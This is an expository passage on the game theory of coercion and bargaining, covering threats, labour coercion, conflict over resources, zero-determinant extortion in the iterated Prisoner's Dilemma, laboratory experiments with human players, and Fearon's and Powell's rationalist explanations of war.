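Nash assumed that the players could enforce their agreement and commit themselves to their threats. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) quotes a definition by the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten that makes this commitment explicit. If the first firm can't commit to its threat, the threat is as empty as in the one-shot example, so the disagreement point returns to 0 and 0, and each firm gets 5.

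Some disagreement points need no commitment, because the players would choose the same actions anyway. In an example from *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), two players who each follow their own interest get 300 and 100. Together they could earn 680, and the solution gives them 440 and 240. Schelling would have called each side's "threat" a warning, because it is what that side would do without an agreement.

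In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) studied a threatener who can commit neither to punishing a refusal nor to sparing a victim who pays, and who can carry out the threat only once. If carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off, the threatener can extract nothing. If carrying it out would leave the threatener better off and the game has a known end, the victim pays nothing and the threatener carries out the threat. If the game has no end, the victim may make a stream of payments, and the threatener holds off because it expects further payments.

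Suppose carrying out the threat would gain the threatener 3 and cost the victim 6, and both value a payment next month at 90% of the same payment today. The victim pays 0.5 a month. After each payment, the threatener expects further payments worth 4.5, which is more than the 3 it would gain by carrying out the threat. All the payments together cost the victim the equivalent of 5 today, which is less than the 6 it would otherwise lose. But if both know which month will be the last, the victim won't pay that month, because the threatener would then carry out the threat anyway. By the same backward reasoning that undermines a reputation for punishing, the victim won't pay in any earlier month either.

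Abreu and Pearce showed that Nash's result can hold without binding threats. In their model, the players interact in every period while they bargain, and can sign an enforceable contract at any time. A threat is how a player treats the other side until they agree. For example, two countries negotiating over trade can keep their tariffs high until they reach a deal. On its own, this setup predicts very little, because many divisions can be equilibria.

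Abreu and Pearce then added a small chance that each player is a stubborn type who follows a fixed strategy whatever the consequences. Rational players have a reason to imitate these types. A player can demand their Nash share in every period, refuse anything less, and keep taking the threat action that Nash's theory recommends. When the chance that a player is actually stubborn is close to zero, this strategy secures almost the whole Nash share. Both players can use it, and their Nash shares add up to everything there is to divide, so they can lose very little to delay.

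A slight doubt about the other side's rationality can replace a binding threat, but the players still need an enforceable contract. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) explains that without one, a player who makes an offer can't guarantee the other side any particular share of future gains, and the many possible equilibria return. The paper concludes that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in long-running games with contracts than in Nash's original game.

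### How much force an employer buys

The players in Nash's model already have the means to hurt each other, but employers who relied on slaves or serfs had to pay for those means. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) examines how much force such an employer would buy. The paper calls this force "guns", a term that also covers guards, the confiscation of identity papers, and courts that favour employers.

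In their model, an employer has found a worker who has no money. The employer chooses an amount of force and offers a contract that sets pay or punishment according to whether the work succeeds. A worker who refuses suffers the force and then escapes to their outside option, the living they could make elsewhere. A worker who accepts decides how hard to work, and more effort makes success more likely. The employer never uses this force on a worker who accepts, but has to buy it in advance for the threat to be real.

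The best contract for the employer pays for success and punishes failure. The gap between pay and punishment motivates the worker, but the contract as a whole must be just good enough that the worker doesn't run away. More force makes running away less attractive, so the employer can lower the pay and increase the punishment by the same amount, keeping the worker equally motivated.

The saving depends on how often the employer has to pay. An extra unit of force saves an average of half a unit in wages if the worker succeeds half the time, and 0.8 units if the worker succeeds 80% of the time. The employer buys force until the next unit would cost more than it saves, so employers who want more effort also use more force.

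#### Outside options and the demand for labour

Acemoglu and Wolitzky found that employers use less force on workers who have somewhere better to go. A worker with a good outside option is expensive to keep, so the employer settles for less effort, pays out less often, and has less to gain from force. A better outside option therefore benefits the worker by more than its own value, because the employer also uses less force. In Nash's formula, by contrast, a player whose disagreement payoff rises by one unit gains only half a unit.

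This result depends on the difficulty of getting a poor worker to make an effort. If the employer could dictate effort, or the worker could pay fines, the employer would still buy force, but the amount would no longer depend on the worker's outside option or the price of the product.

When the product sells for more, or the employer is more productive, each success is worth more to the employer, who then wants more effort and uses more force. Coerced workers are therefore worse off with more productive employers, whereas free workers in standard models usually share in the gains. The same reasoning implies that a slave trade harms people who are already slaves, because the most productive employers bid the most for them.

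Coercion can also sustain itself. A worker who escapes one coercive employer may end up with another, so one employer's use of force makes it less attractive to leave any of the others. Each unit of force that the average employer adds lowers every worker's outside option by one unit if half of those who escape end up with another coercive employer, and by four units if 80% do.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky used the model to address an old dispute about labour shortages. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarce labour encourages slavery and serfdom, because free workers become expensive. Some historians believed instead that the shortage of workers after the Black Death helped to end serfdom in western Europe. In the model, a shortage encourages coercion by raising the price of what workers produce and discourages it by improving their outside options, so the net result depends on which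 effect is larger.

This could explain why serfdom declined in western Europe, where workers could flee to the cities, and grew in eastern Europe, where cities were weak and western buyers wanted the grain. Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer this as a plausible reading of the history but did not test it with data. They mention a study by Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman of nineteenth-century Britain, where the law let employers prosecute workers for leaving. The study's evidence is consistent with the claim that demand for labour encourages coercion.

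#### Who loses

In the model, coercion always reduces the combined welfare of employer and worker. At an 80% success rate, an extra unit of force leaves the worker a full unit worse off but saves the employer only 0.8. The other 0.2 comes from harsher punishment after failures, which benefits nobody, and the employer also has to pay for the force. Coercion makes people work harder, but when force is cheap enough, the extra output is worth less than the effort it takes.

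Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman found in 1974 that slaves in the American South were highly productive, and argued that slavery may have been economically efficient. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model explains the high productivity without supporting that conclusion. An employer who cares only about profit will choose coercion even though the worker loses more than the employer gains, because the worker has no money to pay the employer not to use it.

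### Producing or seizing

The worker in this model can run away but can't fight back. In other models, which Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas helped develop, both sides can arm. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) surveys work on how people divide their resources between producing things and taking what others have produced.

Suppose two players each have 10 units of resources to divide between work and arms. Each unit put into work adds 1 to a common output, while arms add nothing. Their arms determine how the output is split, whether they fight over it or agree on a division that reflects their strength. If both put everything into work, they produce 20 and get 10 each.

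Suppose first that each player's share of the output equals their share of the arms. In equilibrium, each spends 5 on arms, so they produce only 10 and get 5 each. They can't stay disarmed under this rule, because a player who acquired a single rifle would take everything. Hirshleifer pointed out that peace becomes possible if the division depends on the difference between the two sides' arms instead of the ratio, because one rifle then changes the shares only slightly.

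Suppose that, under a rule of that kind, each unit of arms one player has beyond the other's shifts 2% of the output to the better-armed player. The first unit raises a player's share from 50% to 52% but reduces the output from 20 to 19. The player would get 9.88 instead of 10, so neither arms. If each unit shifted 5%, the player would get 55% of 19, or 10.45, and both would arm. With these numbers, neither side arms as long as a unit shifts no more than 2.5% of the output. In general, a player has no reason to start arming if the first bit of arms increases their share by a smaller proportion than it reduces the output.

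Property rights make this condition easier to meet. If the law protected half of what each player produced, leaving only the rest to fight over, neither would arm unless a unit of arms moved more than 7.5% of the contested output, three times the previous limit. Garfinkel and Skaperdas therefore treat conflict as a result of property rights not being enforced perfectly and at no cost.

Cooperation also requires the players' work to be similar enough in value. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, showed that players can avoid conflict even when they meet only once, but one may dominate the other while they cooperate. Other things being equal, the player whose resources are less productive has more power.

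To see why, suppose the second player becomes twice as productive, so the two can now produce 30. Each unit of arms still shifts 2% of the output to the player who makes it. The first player gives up only 1 unit of output for each unit of arms, and there is now more output to claim, so they make 2.5 units. The second player would give up 2 units of output for each unit of arms, so they do better making none. Together they produce 27.5, of which the first player gets about 15.1 and the second about 12.4. If both players had become twice as productive, neither would have armed.

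## Extortion in repeated games

A coercer can also use a reputation for punishing against a single target it meets repeatedly. In the one-shot example, the proposer gained 10 and the target lost 4 if the target complied, while the proposer lost 2 and the target lost 6 if the proposer punished a refusal. Suppose they play this game every round, with no known last round, and both expect the target to comply. If the target ever refuses, both expect the proposer to punish once and the target to go back to complying. If the proposer ever lets a refusal pass, both expect that the target will never comply again and the proposer will never punish again.

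The proposer now loses 2 by punishing but keeps an income of 10 a round. Punishing is worthwhile, and the threat therefore credible, if the proposer values a payoff next round at more than a sixth of the same payoff today.

Repetition supports trade in the same way. The proposer could buy compliance for 5 every round, with both sides expecting trade to end if either cheats. A proposer who kept the money would get 10 once instead of 5 every round, so paying is better if the proposer values a payoff next round at more than half of the same payoff now. In another equilibrium, the target always refuses and the proposer never punishes.

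### The folk theorem

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because it was widely known among them in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. If a game repeats without a known end and the players care enough about the future, any possible division of the payoffs can be the average outcome of an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can hold them to. The players keep to an agreed pattern of actions, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold that player to this lowest payoff.

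The punishers also need a reason to punish. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, solved this for two players by having both punish each other for a fixed number of rounds whenever either departs from the prescribed strategy, including by failing to punish. With more players, their proof relies on rewarding those who carry out a punishment, which is possible in most games but not all.

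In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player can guarantee at least 1 a round by always defecting. In one equilibrium, both players always cooperate and get 3 each per round. In another, Column always cooperates while Row defects every second round, so Row averages 4 and Column 1.5. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever. Column accepts this because 1.5 is better than 1, but has to be more patient than under the equal deal. Column must value the next round at about 84% of the current one or more, whereas the equal deal requires only 50% from each player.

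When players know which round is last, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma breaks down, and so does a reputation for punishing. A small chance that a player is irrational can restore cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a theorist can support any of the same divisions in a long game with a known end by choosing the kind of irrationality.

In a long relationship, payoffs alone don't determine whether agents coerce each other. The same payoffs are consistent with fair trade, tribute and defiance, and which one happens depends on what the players expect of each other.

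### Forcing an unequal split

The unequal deal between Row and Column works only if both expect it. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that one player can impose a rule for dividing the gains without this shared expectation. The other player's choices affect the size of the gains but can't change the rule.

The strategies Press and Dyson found depend only on the last round. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. Press and Dyson derived them using determinants from linear algebra and called them zero-determinant strategies. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a more elementary proof, which goes roughly as follows.

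A player who switches from cooperating to defecting has to switch back before they can do so again, so over a long game the two kinds of switch are equally common. If the player cooperated last round and will cooperate again with probability 11/13, their chance of cooperating goes from 1 to 11/13, a change of −2/13. If they defected last round and will now cooperate with probability 7/26, it goes from 0 to 7/26, a change of +7/26. Because the switches balance, these changes average out to zero over a long game, whatever the other player does.

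The player can choose the four probabilities so that each change is proportional to some combination of the two players' payoffs in the last round. That combination must then average zero too. Suppose an extortioner wants to gain three times as much as the victim, counting from the 1 that each gets when both defect. The right combination is the extortioner's gain minus three times the victim's gain:

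| Last round | Extortioner's gain above 1 | Victim's gain above 1 | Combination | Change in chance of cooperating | New chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | −4/26 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | −13/26 | 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | +7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the combination by 26 keeps every probability between 0 and 1. Any number from 13 upwards would do, and a larger one only makes the extortioner slower to switch. If s₁ and s₂ are the average payoffs of the extortioner and the victim, the result is

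s₁ − 1 = 3(s₂ − 1)

The number 3 is the extortion factor. With a factor of 1, the same method can produce tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move and gives both players the same average payoff.

#### Why the victim does best to yield

Suppose the victim always cooperates. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average and defects in the other 4. The victim gets 3 when the extortioner cooperates and 0 when it defects, for an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. The extortioner gets 3 when it cooperates and 5 when it defects, for an average of 41/11, or about 3.73.

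If the victim instead tosses a coin each round to decide whether to cooperate, the victim averages about 1.52 and the extortioner 2.56. If the victim always defects, the extortioner soon stops cooperating and both get 1. To reduce the extortioner's payoff, the victim must give up a third as much of their own. A victim who wants the highest payoff for themselves and can't change the extortioner's strategy should therefore cooperate every round.

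A longer memory doesn't help the victim. Press and Dyson proved that for any victim with a long memory, there is one who remembers only one round and would give the extortioner the same score. They also simulated victims who knew nothing about extortion and made small changes that raised their own score. Against an extortion factor of 5, all ten victims they plotted ended up giving the extortioner the maximum score, 3.94, while getting 1.59 themselves. Press and Dyson did not prove that every learner would reach this outcome.

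The extortioner can't raise the factor indefinitely, because the victim would be left with almost no reason to cooperate. As the factor rises, the extortioner's best possible score approaches 4.33, but the victim's approaches 1, which the victim could get by always defecting.

Whether this kind of extortion counts as coercion depends on the baseline. The victim always gets at least 1 on average in this game. If two firms would each earn 1 by ignoring each other, the extortioner is making a stingy offer. If they would each earn 1 in a price war that the extortioner threatens to start, the extortioner is coercing the other firm.

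#### The extortioner has to be committed

The argument for yielding assumes that the extortioner won't change strategy. A victim who thinks the extortioner might relent can refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' scores, in the hope of a better deal. Press and Dyson compared this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. They advised an extortioner facing a simple learner to fix the strategy and "go to lunch", because resistance can't change a fixed strategy. Against someone who can reason about the extortioner's intentions, the extortioner should stay and watch for signs of refusal.

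The extortioner also has a reason to abandon the strategy when it succeeds. Once the victim cooperates unconditionally, the extortioner could get 5 a round by always defecting, instead of 3.73. Extortion is therefore not a best response to unconditional cooperation, so the two strategies are not an equilibrium. In the unequal deal described earlier, Row defects only every second round because Column would punish anything more. An unconditional cooperator never punishes, so an extortioner facing one would need some other reason not to take more.

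### Extortioners meeting each other

An extortioner never cooperates after both players have defected. When two extortioners meet, they sooner or later defect in the same round, and from then on both always defect. Each therefore averages 1 per round, the payoff for mutual defection. This hardly matters while extortioners are rare, but players imitate successful strategies, so extortioners come to meet each other more often.

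Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can resist a small number of newcomers using any other strategy. Adami and Hintze (2012) pointed out in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* that extortion fails this test for any finite extortion factor. This is because extortioners get 1 from each other, while a newcomer who cooperates gets more than 1 from them.

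An extortioner can even win every match and still die out. Consider a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, whose user repeats their last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after 0 or 1. Against an extortioner with a factor of 3, the average payoffs are:

| Payoff to the player using | Against an extortioner | Against win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 1 | 2.36 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1.45 | 3 |

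The extortioner outscores win-stay, lose-shift by 2.36 to 1.45 when they play each other. But win-stay, lose-shift scores higher than extortion against each of the two strategies, so in a large population it earns more on average whatever the mixture, and it spreads.

Adami and Hintze thought extortioners could escape this problem if they recognised and cooperated with each other. But they expected the advantage to be short-lived, since the extortioners' victims would evolve ways to defeat the recognition.

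Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which players copy successful players and occasionally try a new strategy. The players could choose among extortion, tit-for-tat, win-stay/lose-shift, always cooperating and always defecting. Extortion was never the most common choice, but it helped cooperation get started. An extortioner does exactly as well as a defector in a population of defectors, so extortion can spread there by chance. Once defectors are rare, win-stay/lose-shift can take over.

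When all strategies that remember only the previous round were allowed, extortion did well only in very small populations, up to about ten players with the parameters used. In a group that small, lowering a rival's score matters almost as much as raising your own, and in a group of two, all that matters is outscoring the other player.

Extortion can also last when the extortioners and their victims belong to separate populations, such as rulers and subjects, because extortioners then never have to play each other. But they still have to resist switching to constant defection once their victims cooperate. Hilbe and colleagues modelled a host species and the faster-evolving microbes living inside it. The microbes gained at first because they adapted quickly to each host. In the long run the slower hosts became extortioners and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. When the two species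 evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other.

Adapting slowly is an advantage because it acts as a form of commitment. The side that adapts quickly treats the other's behaviour as fixed and chooses its best response, which is what an extortioner needs a victim to do. The question of which side adapts faster also arises when artificial agents learn by playing each other, and some of these agents have learned to extort.

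### What people do when someone extorts them

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested whether people yield to extortion. Sixty biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without knowing what their opponent was or how long the game would last. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents.

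Thirty students faced an extortioner with a factor of either 3 or 1.5. The other thirty faced a generous program. Each player gets 30 cents when both always cooperate, and when they earn less than that, the generous program takes the larger loss. With a factor of 3, it falls 3 cents short of 30 for every cent the human falls short. In all four versions, the students would have earned the most by always cooperating.

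The extortioners earned more than the students they played, as the theory predicts. But the students cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds against them, compared with 67.7% against the generous programs. The harsher extortioner averaged 19.2 cents a round, though full cooperation would have given it about 37. The milder one averaged 20.8 cents, and the two generous programs averaged 23.5 and 23.7.

Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Against extortioners it rose only from 30.3% to 39.7%, a change small enough to be chance, and a third of these students never cooperated in the last ten rounds. Cooperating 10% less against the harsher extortioner cost a student 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues noted that this ratio, about 2.6, is close to the usual one in experiments where people can pay to punish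 others.

They thought the students might have cared about fairness, or might have had too little time to work out that cooperating was in their interest. They considered fairness the more likely explanation, because people learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated and offered similar incentives. More than half of the participants also said that equality had influenced their decisions.

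#### When extortion did better

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, changed both conditions. They used the two programs with a factor of 3 from the earlier experiment and recruited 256 students, in eight groups of 32. Half the students played 60 rounds and half 500. They told half the students at each length that the opponent was a computer.

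The extortionate program outscored the generous one only when people knew they were playing a computer and the game lasted 500 rounds. It then averaged 2.943 points a round, compared with 2.263 for the generous program; mutual cooperation gives 3. The two programs scored about the same when people knew but played only 60 rounds. Against people who didn't know, the generous program scored higher, and its lead was larger over 500 rounds than over 60.

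This suggests that lack of time alone doesn't explain the earlier result, since people who thought they might be facing a person still resisted after hundreds of rounds. Wang and colleagues suggested that people are less likely to demand fairness from a machine. People also have less reason to punish an extortioner they know is a program, because it is unlikely to change its strategy in response.

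In the long games where people knew they were playing a machine, their cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56.3% in the first 100 rounds to 75.7% in the last 100. Over the last 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.127, more than the 3 it would have got from mutual cooperation. But its average over the whole game was slightly below 3, so extortion took hundreds of rounds to overtake mutual cooperation.

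Another reason the extortioner outscored the generous program is that the generous program did badly. People cooperated with it only 64.5% of the time, about the same as with the extortioner, and it bore most of the resulting losses. The factor of 3 implies that people earned about 2.75 a round against the generous program and 1.65 against the extortioner, so the two players together earned more when the program was generous.

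#### People as extortioners

In these experiments, the extortionist was a computer that never changed its strategy. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) had people play each other and found that many do try to get more than their partner. These attempts succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, they made cooperation break down. We would expect this if victims yield to demands that they think will last.

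Power over the victim can help an extortioner. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* describes an experiment in which one person in each group could replace a partner. Thirteen of the 29 people with this power behaved as extortioners, cooperating in 37.1% of rounds while their partners cooperated in 59.2%. They earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for powerful players who did not extort, and their partners earned 16.1 instead of 22.1. Players chose whether to extort, so the extortioners may have differed from the others in other ways or had more compliant partners. Still, the result fits Acemoglu and Wolitzky's finding that coercion is more profitable when the victim has no better option.

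Rewards from outside the game can also affect whether extortion succeeds. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, describe experiments in which people received a bonus for being more competitive than their partners. Some partners who had been resisting extortion eventually gave up and lost, though their occasional defections still reduced the extortioners' earnings. A bonus for winning gives an extortioner less reason to care how much they earn in the game itself. The extortioners in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* faced incentives of this kind.

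### Unbending strategies

The students who refused to cooperate with the extortioner gave up some of their own payoff to punish it, but the extortioner was a program with a fixed strategy and could not learn from the punishment. Chen and Fu studied the reverse case, where the victim's strategy is fixed and the extortioner adapts. They call the victim's strategy unbending if the extortioner earns less by demanding more.

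The generous strategy from the experiments is one example. Suppose its user falls short of 3 by twice as much as the extortioner does. The extortioner, meanwhile, makes sure of gaining some multiple of the other player's gain above 1. Each rule restricts the two average payoffs to a straight line, so the outcome has to be the point where the lines cross. Raising the extortion factor moves that point down the generous player's line, and both players lose:

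| Extortion factor | Extortioner's payoff if the victim always cooperates | Extortioner's payoff against the generous player | Generous player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 3.31 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 2.05 | 1.11 |

An extortioner who wants as many points as possible should lower the factor to 1 and split the gains equally. The generous player never has to identify the extortioner or change tactics.

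But the extortioner does have to respond. Against an extortioner who stays at a factor of 3 whatever happens, the generous player gets 1.4 instead of the 1.91 they could have had by yielding. Like extortion, then, an unbending strategy does well against a player who adapts and badly against one who is equally stubborn. Press and Dyson assumed that the extortioner's strategy was fixed, while Chen and Fu assumed for their main result that the victim's strategy was.

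Chen and Fu also modelled games in which both players adapt, but at different speeds. They found that the unbending player could still bring about fairness and cooperation, even when learning quickly, as long as that player stayed somewhat unbending. In a simulated population of 100, unbending strategies were more common than average, and extortion almost disappeared when success strongly affected which strategies people copied.

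They also found that the payoffs themselves can limit extortion. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a round in which only one player cooperates gives the two players 5 in total, more than the 2 they get when both defect. In some Prisoner's Dilemmas, such a round gives them less in total than mutual defection does. Suppose a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 3, while mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. An extortioner with a factor of 2 who meets win-stay, lose-shift then averages about −0.45, and the other player about −0.23. The extortioner still enforces the two-to-one ratio, but because both players lose, it loses twice as much as the other player.

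### Using the same power to align incentives

A player who can tie two payoffs together doesn't have to take the larger one. If the factor linking them is 1, the other player can raise their own payoff only by raising both equally. In *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues (2025) studied how an agent could learn to do this in games where the situation changes from round to round. They call such an agent an enforcer. For the other player, the enforcer turns a mixed-motive game into a fully cooperative one.

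In one of their games, a red player and a blue player can pick up coins that alternate between the two colours. A player gains 1 for picking up any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Each player does better by taking every coin, but both do better if each takes only their own colour, so over time the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The enforcer learned from experience, without coordinating with anyone. It played 100 opponents in a row, each using a random strategy. After every round, it adjusted its own strategy so that later rounds would, on average, cancel any lead either player had gained in that round. By the end, almost any opponent would have received about the same payoff as the enforcer. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the same procedure produced something close to tit-for-tat.

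An enforcer also doesn't need to know which outcome is best. McAvoy and colleagues tested this in a game with two levels of cooperation. At the lower level, a player gives up 1 and the other gains 3, while at the higher level a player gives up 2.5 and the other gains 4. Two players therefore get 2 each if both choose the lower level, but only 1.5 if both choose the higher. The enforcer aimed only for equal payoffs, which gave a selfish opponent a reason to move towards the lower, more efficient level.

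The opponent still has to find the better strategies. When the enforcer played against a selfish learning algorithm in a game where most rounds had no payoff, average payoffs rose over 100 runs, but some runs made little progress. In the one slow run examined, the enforcer had already aligned the incentives, but the learning algorithm had failed to find the better strategies available.

The enforcer also gives up pursuing its own payoff directly. It has to keep to its strategy and rely on the opponent's self-interest to raise both scores, even though it could earn more against many opponents by exploiting them. The examples were small, with two players in equivalent positions, and McAvoy and colleagues left open how far the method extends to larger groups and more complicated settings. One reason they gave for aiming at equality was that two players with fair strategies can keep cooperating,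 while two extortioners end up defecting.

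## The view that rational agents settle

When a coercer carries out a threat, both sides usually lose. In the one-shot example, a sale would have benefited both. On the second view, agents who foresee such losses will agree to avoid them, so a fight between capable agents needs a special explanation. The best-known version of this argument comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states that expect a war to be costly don't settle beforehand on terms both would prefer to fighting.

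### Why a deal exists

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 in the fighting whoever wins. On average, A would get 50 from a war and B would get 30, so both prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to war. Fearon called this range the bargaining range. Its width is 20, the total that the two sides would lose by fighting.

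A gets a better deal if it is stronger, but there is still a range of splits that both sides prefer to war. If A's chance of winning were 0.9, those splits would give A between 80 and 100. In general, if A wins with probability p, and war costs A and B fractions a and b of the prize, both sides prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b.

A common explanation for war is that states fight when each expects to gain more than the war will cost. A and B both meet that condition, with expected net gains of 50 and 30, but they would still do better by splitting the prize.

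The argument assumes that neither side likes to gamble. A leader who prefers a 60% chance of everything to a guaranteed 60% share might turn down a good deal. Fearon doubted that many leaders have been like this, though he thought Hitler might have been. The argument also assumes that the two sides can divide the prize. Two princes can't share a throne, but rivals can usually pay each other, trade concessions on other issues or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

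Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that a lottery can make a deal possible even when nobody can divide the prize. A draw that A wins with probability 0.6 is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is 10 more for each than a war with the same odds. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that the two sides could run the draw on a war simulator they both trust. If A loses the draw, it gets nothing, but it can still expect 50 from fighting. The lottery works only if the loser accepts the result, so Powell classed indivisible prizes as a commitment problem.

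### Private information

Two sides can also fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to war. Suppose A doesn't know how strong B is. A would win with probability 0.8 against a weak B and 0.4 against a strong one, and a war still costs each side 10. A weak B expects 10 from fighting, so it will let A have up to 90, while a strong B expects 50 and will let A have up to 50. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

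| A's demand | A's payoff if B is weak | A's payoff if B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 (B accepts) | 50 (B accepts) |
| 90 | 90 (B accepts) | 30 on average (B fights) |

If B is weak with probability q, demanding 90 earns A an average of 90q + 30(1 − q), which is more than the safe 50 when q exceeds one third. If q is one half, A averages 60 by demanding 90, and war breaks out half the time. A has not miscalculated, but war leaves A with 30 and B with 50, and a split of 40 and 60 would have given each 10 more.

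B could tell A that it is strong, but a weak B would say the same thing, because it would get 50 instead of 10 if A believed it. Fearon proved that in games like this one, announcements that B can make without giving anything up don't change A's demand or the risk of war, at least when A doesn't choose its demands at random. To convince A, B has to do something that would make a weak B lose more than the 40 it would gain from being believed. States mobilize troops or sign alliances for this reason, and some of these signals work because they create a real risk of war.

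In July 1914, Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warnings had little effect because German leaders knew that Russia would have reason to issue them even if it didn't intend to fight.

Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It couldn't use this knowledge to win concessions, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its strength, and revealing its war plan would have ruined the plan.

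Fearon did not think mutual confidence was enough to explain a war between rational states. If A and B each think they have an 80% chance of winning, each expects 70 from a war and no split satisfies both. But two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so each should treat the other's confidence as evidence that it has itself overlooked something. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders reasoned this way during a crisis. He suggested that leaders' limited ability to analyse a complicated war might explain such disagreements better than secret information does. If so, more capable agents should disagree less often.

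Powell objected that private information is a poor explanation for long wars. After a few years of fighting, each side knows the other's strength and determination fairly well, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Private information also explains 1939 poorly. Britain became more willing to fight as it learned what Hitler wanted. If uncertainty had been the only obstacle to a settlement, learning this should have made Britain more willing to settle.

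Even where private information causes wars, knowing this may not let us predict which disputes will end in one. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example where q is one half, an observer who knows only what A knows can only guess whether there will be a war.

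### Shifting power

A and B can also fail to settle even when they know everything about each other. Suppose they have a prize of 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year, and a war this year would decide who gets both. A has a 0.3 chance of winning a war now but will have a 0.9 chance next year. Each side loses 10 from fighting, whichever year the war happens.

If B attacks now, it can expect 70% of 200, minus 10, which is 130. If it waits, it can get at most the whole 100 this year. Next year A will be able to get 80 by fighting and won't accept less, which leaves B at most 20. Waiting gives B at most 120 in total, so it attacks.

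A would gladly prevent this. If A gave B all of this year's prize and 40 of next year's, B would get 140 and A would get 60, and each would be 10 better off than if they fought now. But B knows that A will have no reason to hand over the 40 next year.

Powell showed that the same condition explains several kinds of conflict, including coups, civil wars and wars between states. Bargaining breaks down when the amount one side can get by fighting rises by more than the two sides save by keeping the peace. In this example, A can get 50 by fighting this year and 80 next year, a rise of 30, while peace saves only 20. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.7 instead of 0.9, A could get 60 next year, a rise of only 10, and a peaceful deal would be possible.

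As Fearon stressed, B attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once A is stronger, not because it expects A to attack later. A rising power may therefore have a reason to limit its own growth, if its rival can check that it has done so.

The same problem arises when the thing in dispute is a source of strength. In 1939, Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. Finland refused to give them up, partly because it feared he would use them to demand more. The two countries then fought a war that, in Fearon's reading, both had wanted to avoid.

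An advantage to striking first also makes promises hard to keep. If, in the earlier example with a single prize of 100, A's chance of winning is 0.75 when it attacks first and 0.45 when B does, A can expect 65 from a surprise attack and B can expect 45. These total 110, so no split of 100 keeps both from attacking. With a smaller advantage, such as 0.65 and 0.55, a peaceful split has to give A between 55 and 65, half the original range. Fearon thought that first-strike advantages usually made wars more likely by narrowing this range rather than eliminating it. Repeating the game may not help either, because a player who has been eliminated can't play tit-for-tat.

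Keeping the peace can also cost more than fighting. Suppose A and B have 100 between them, and each must spend 15 on arms to deter the other. A war would end their dispute and make those arms unnecessary. Peace leaves them 70 to share, while war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, or 80 in total. Powell considered this a separate cause of war because it depends on the cost of deterrence and doesn't require a shift in power.

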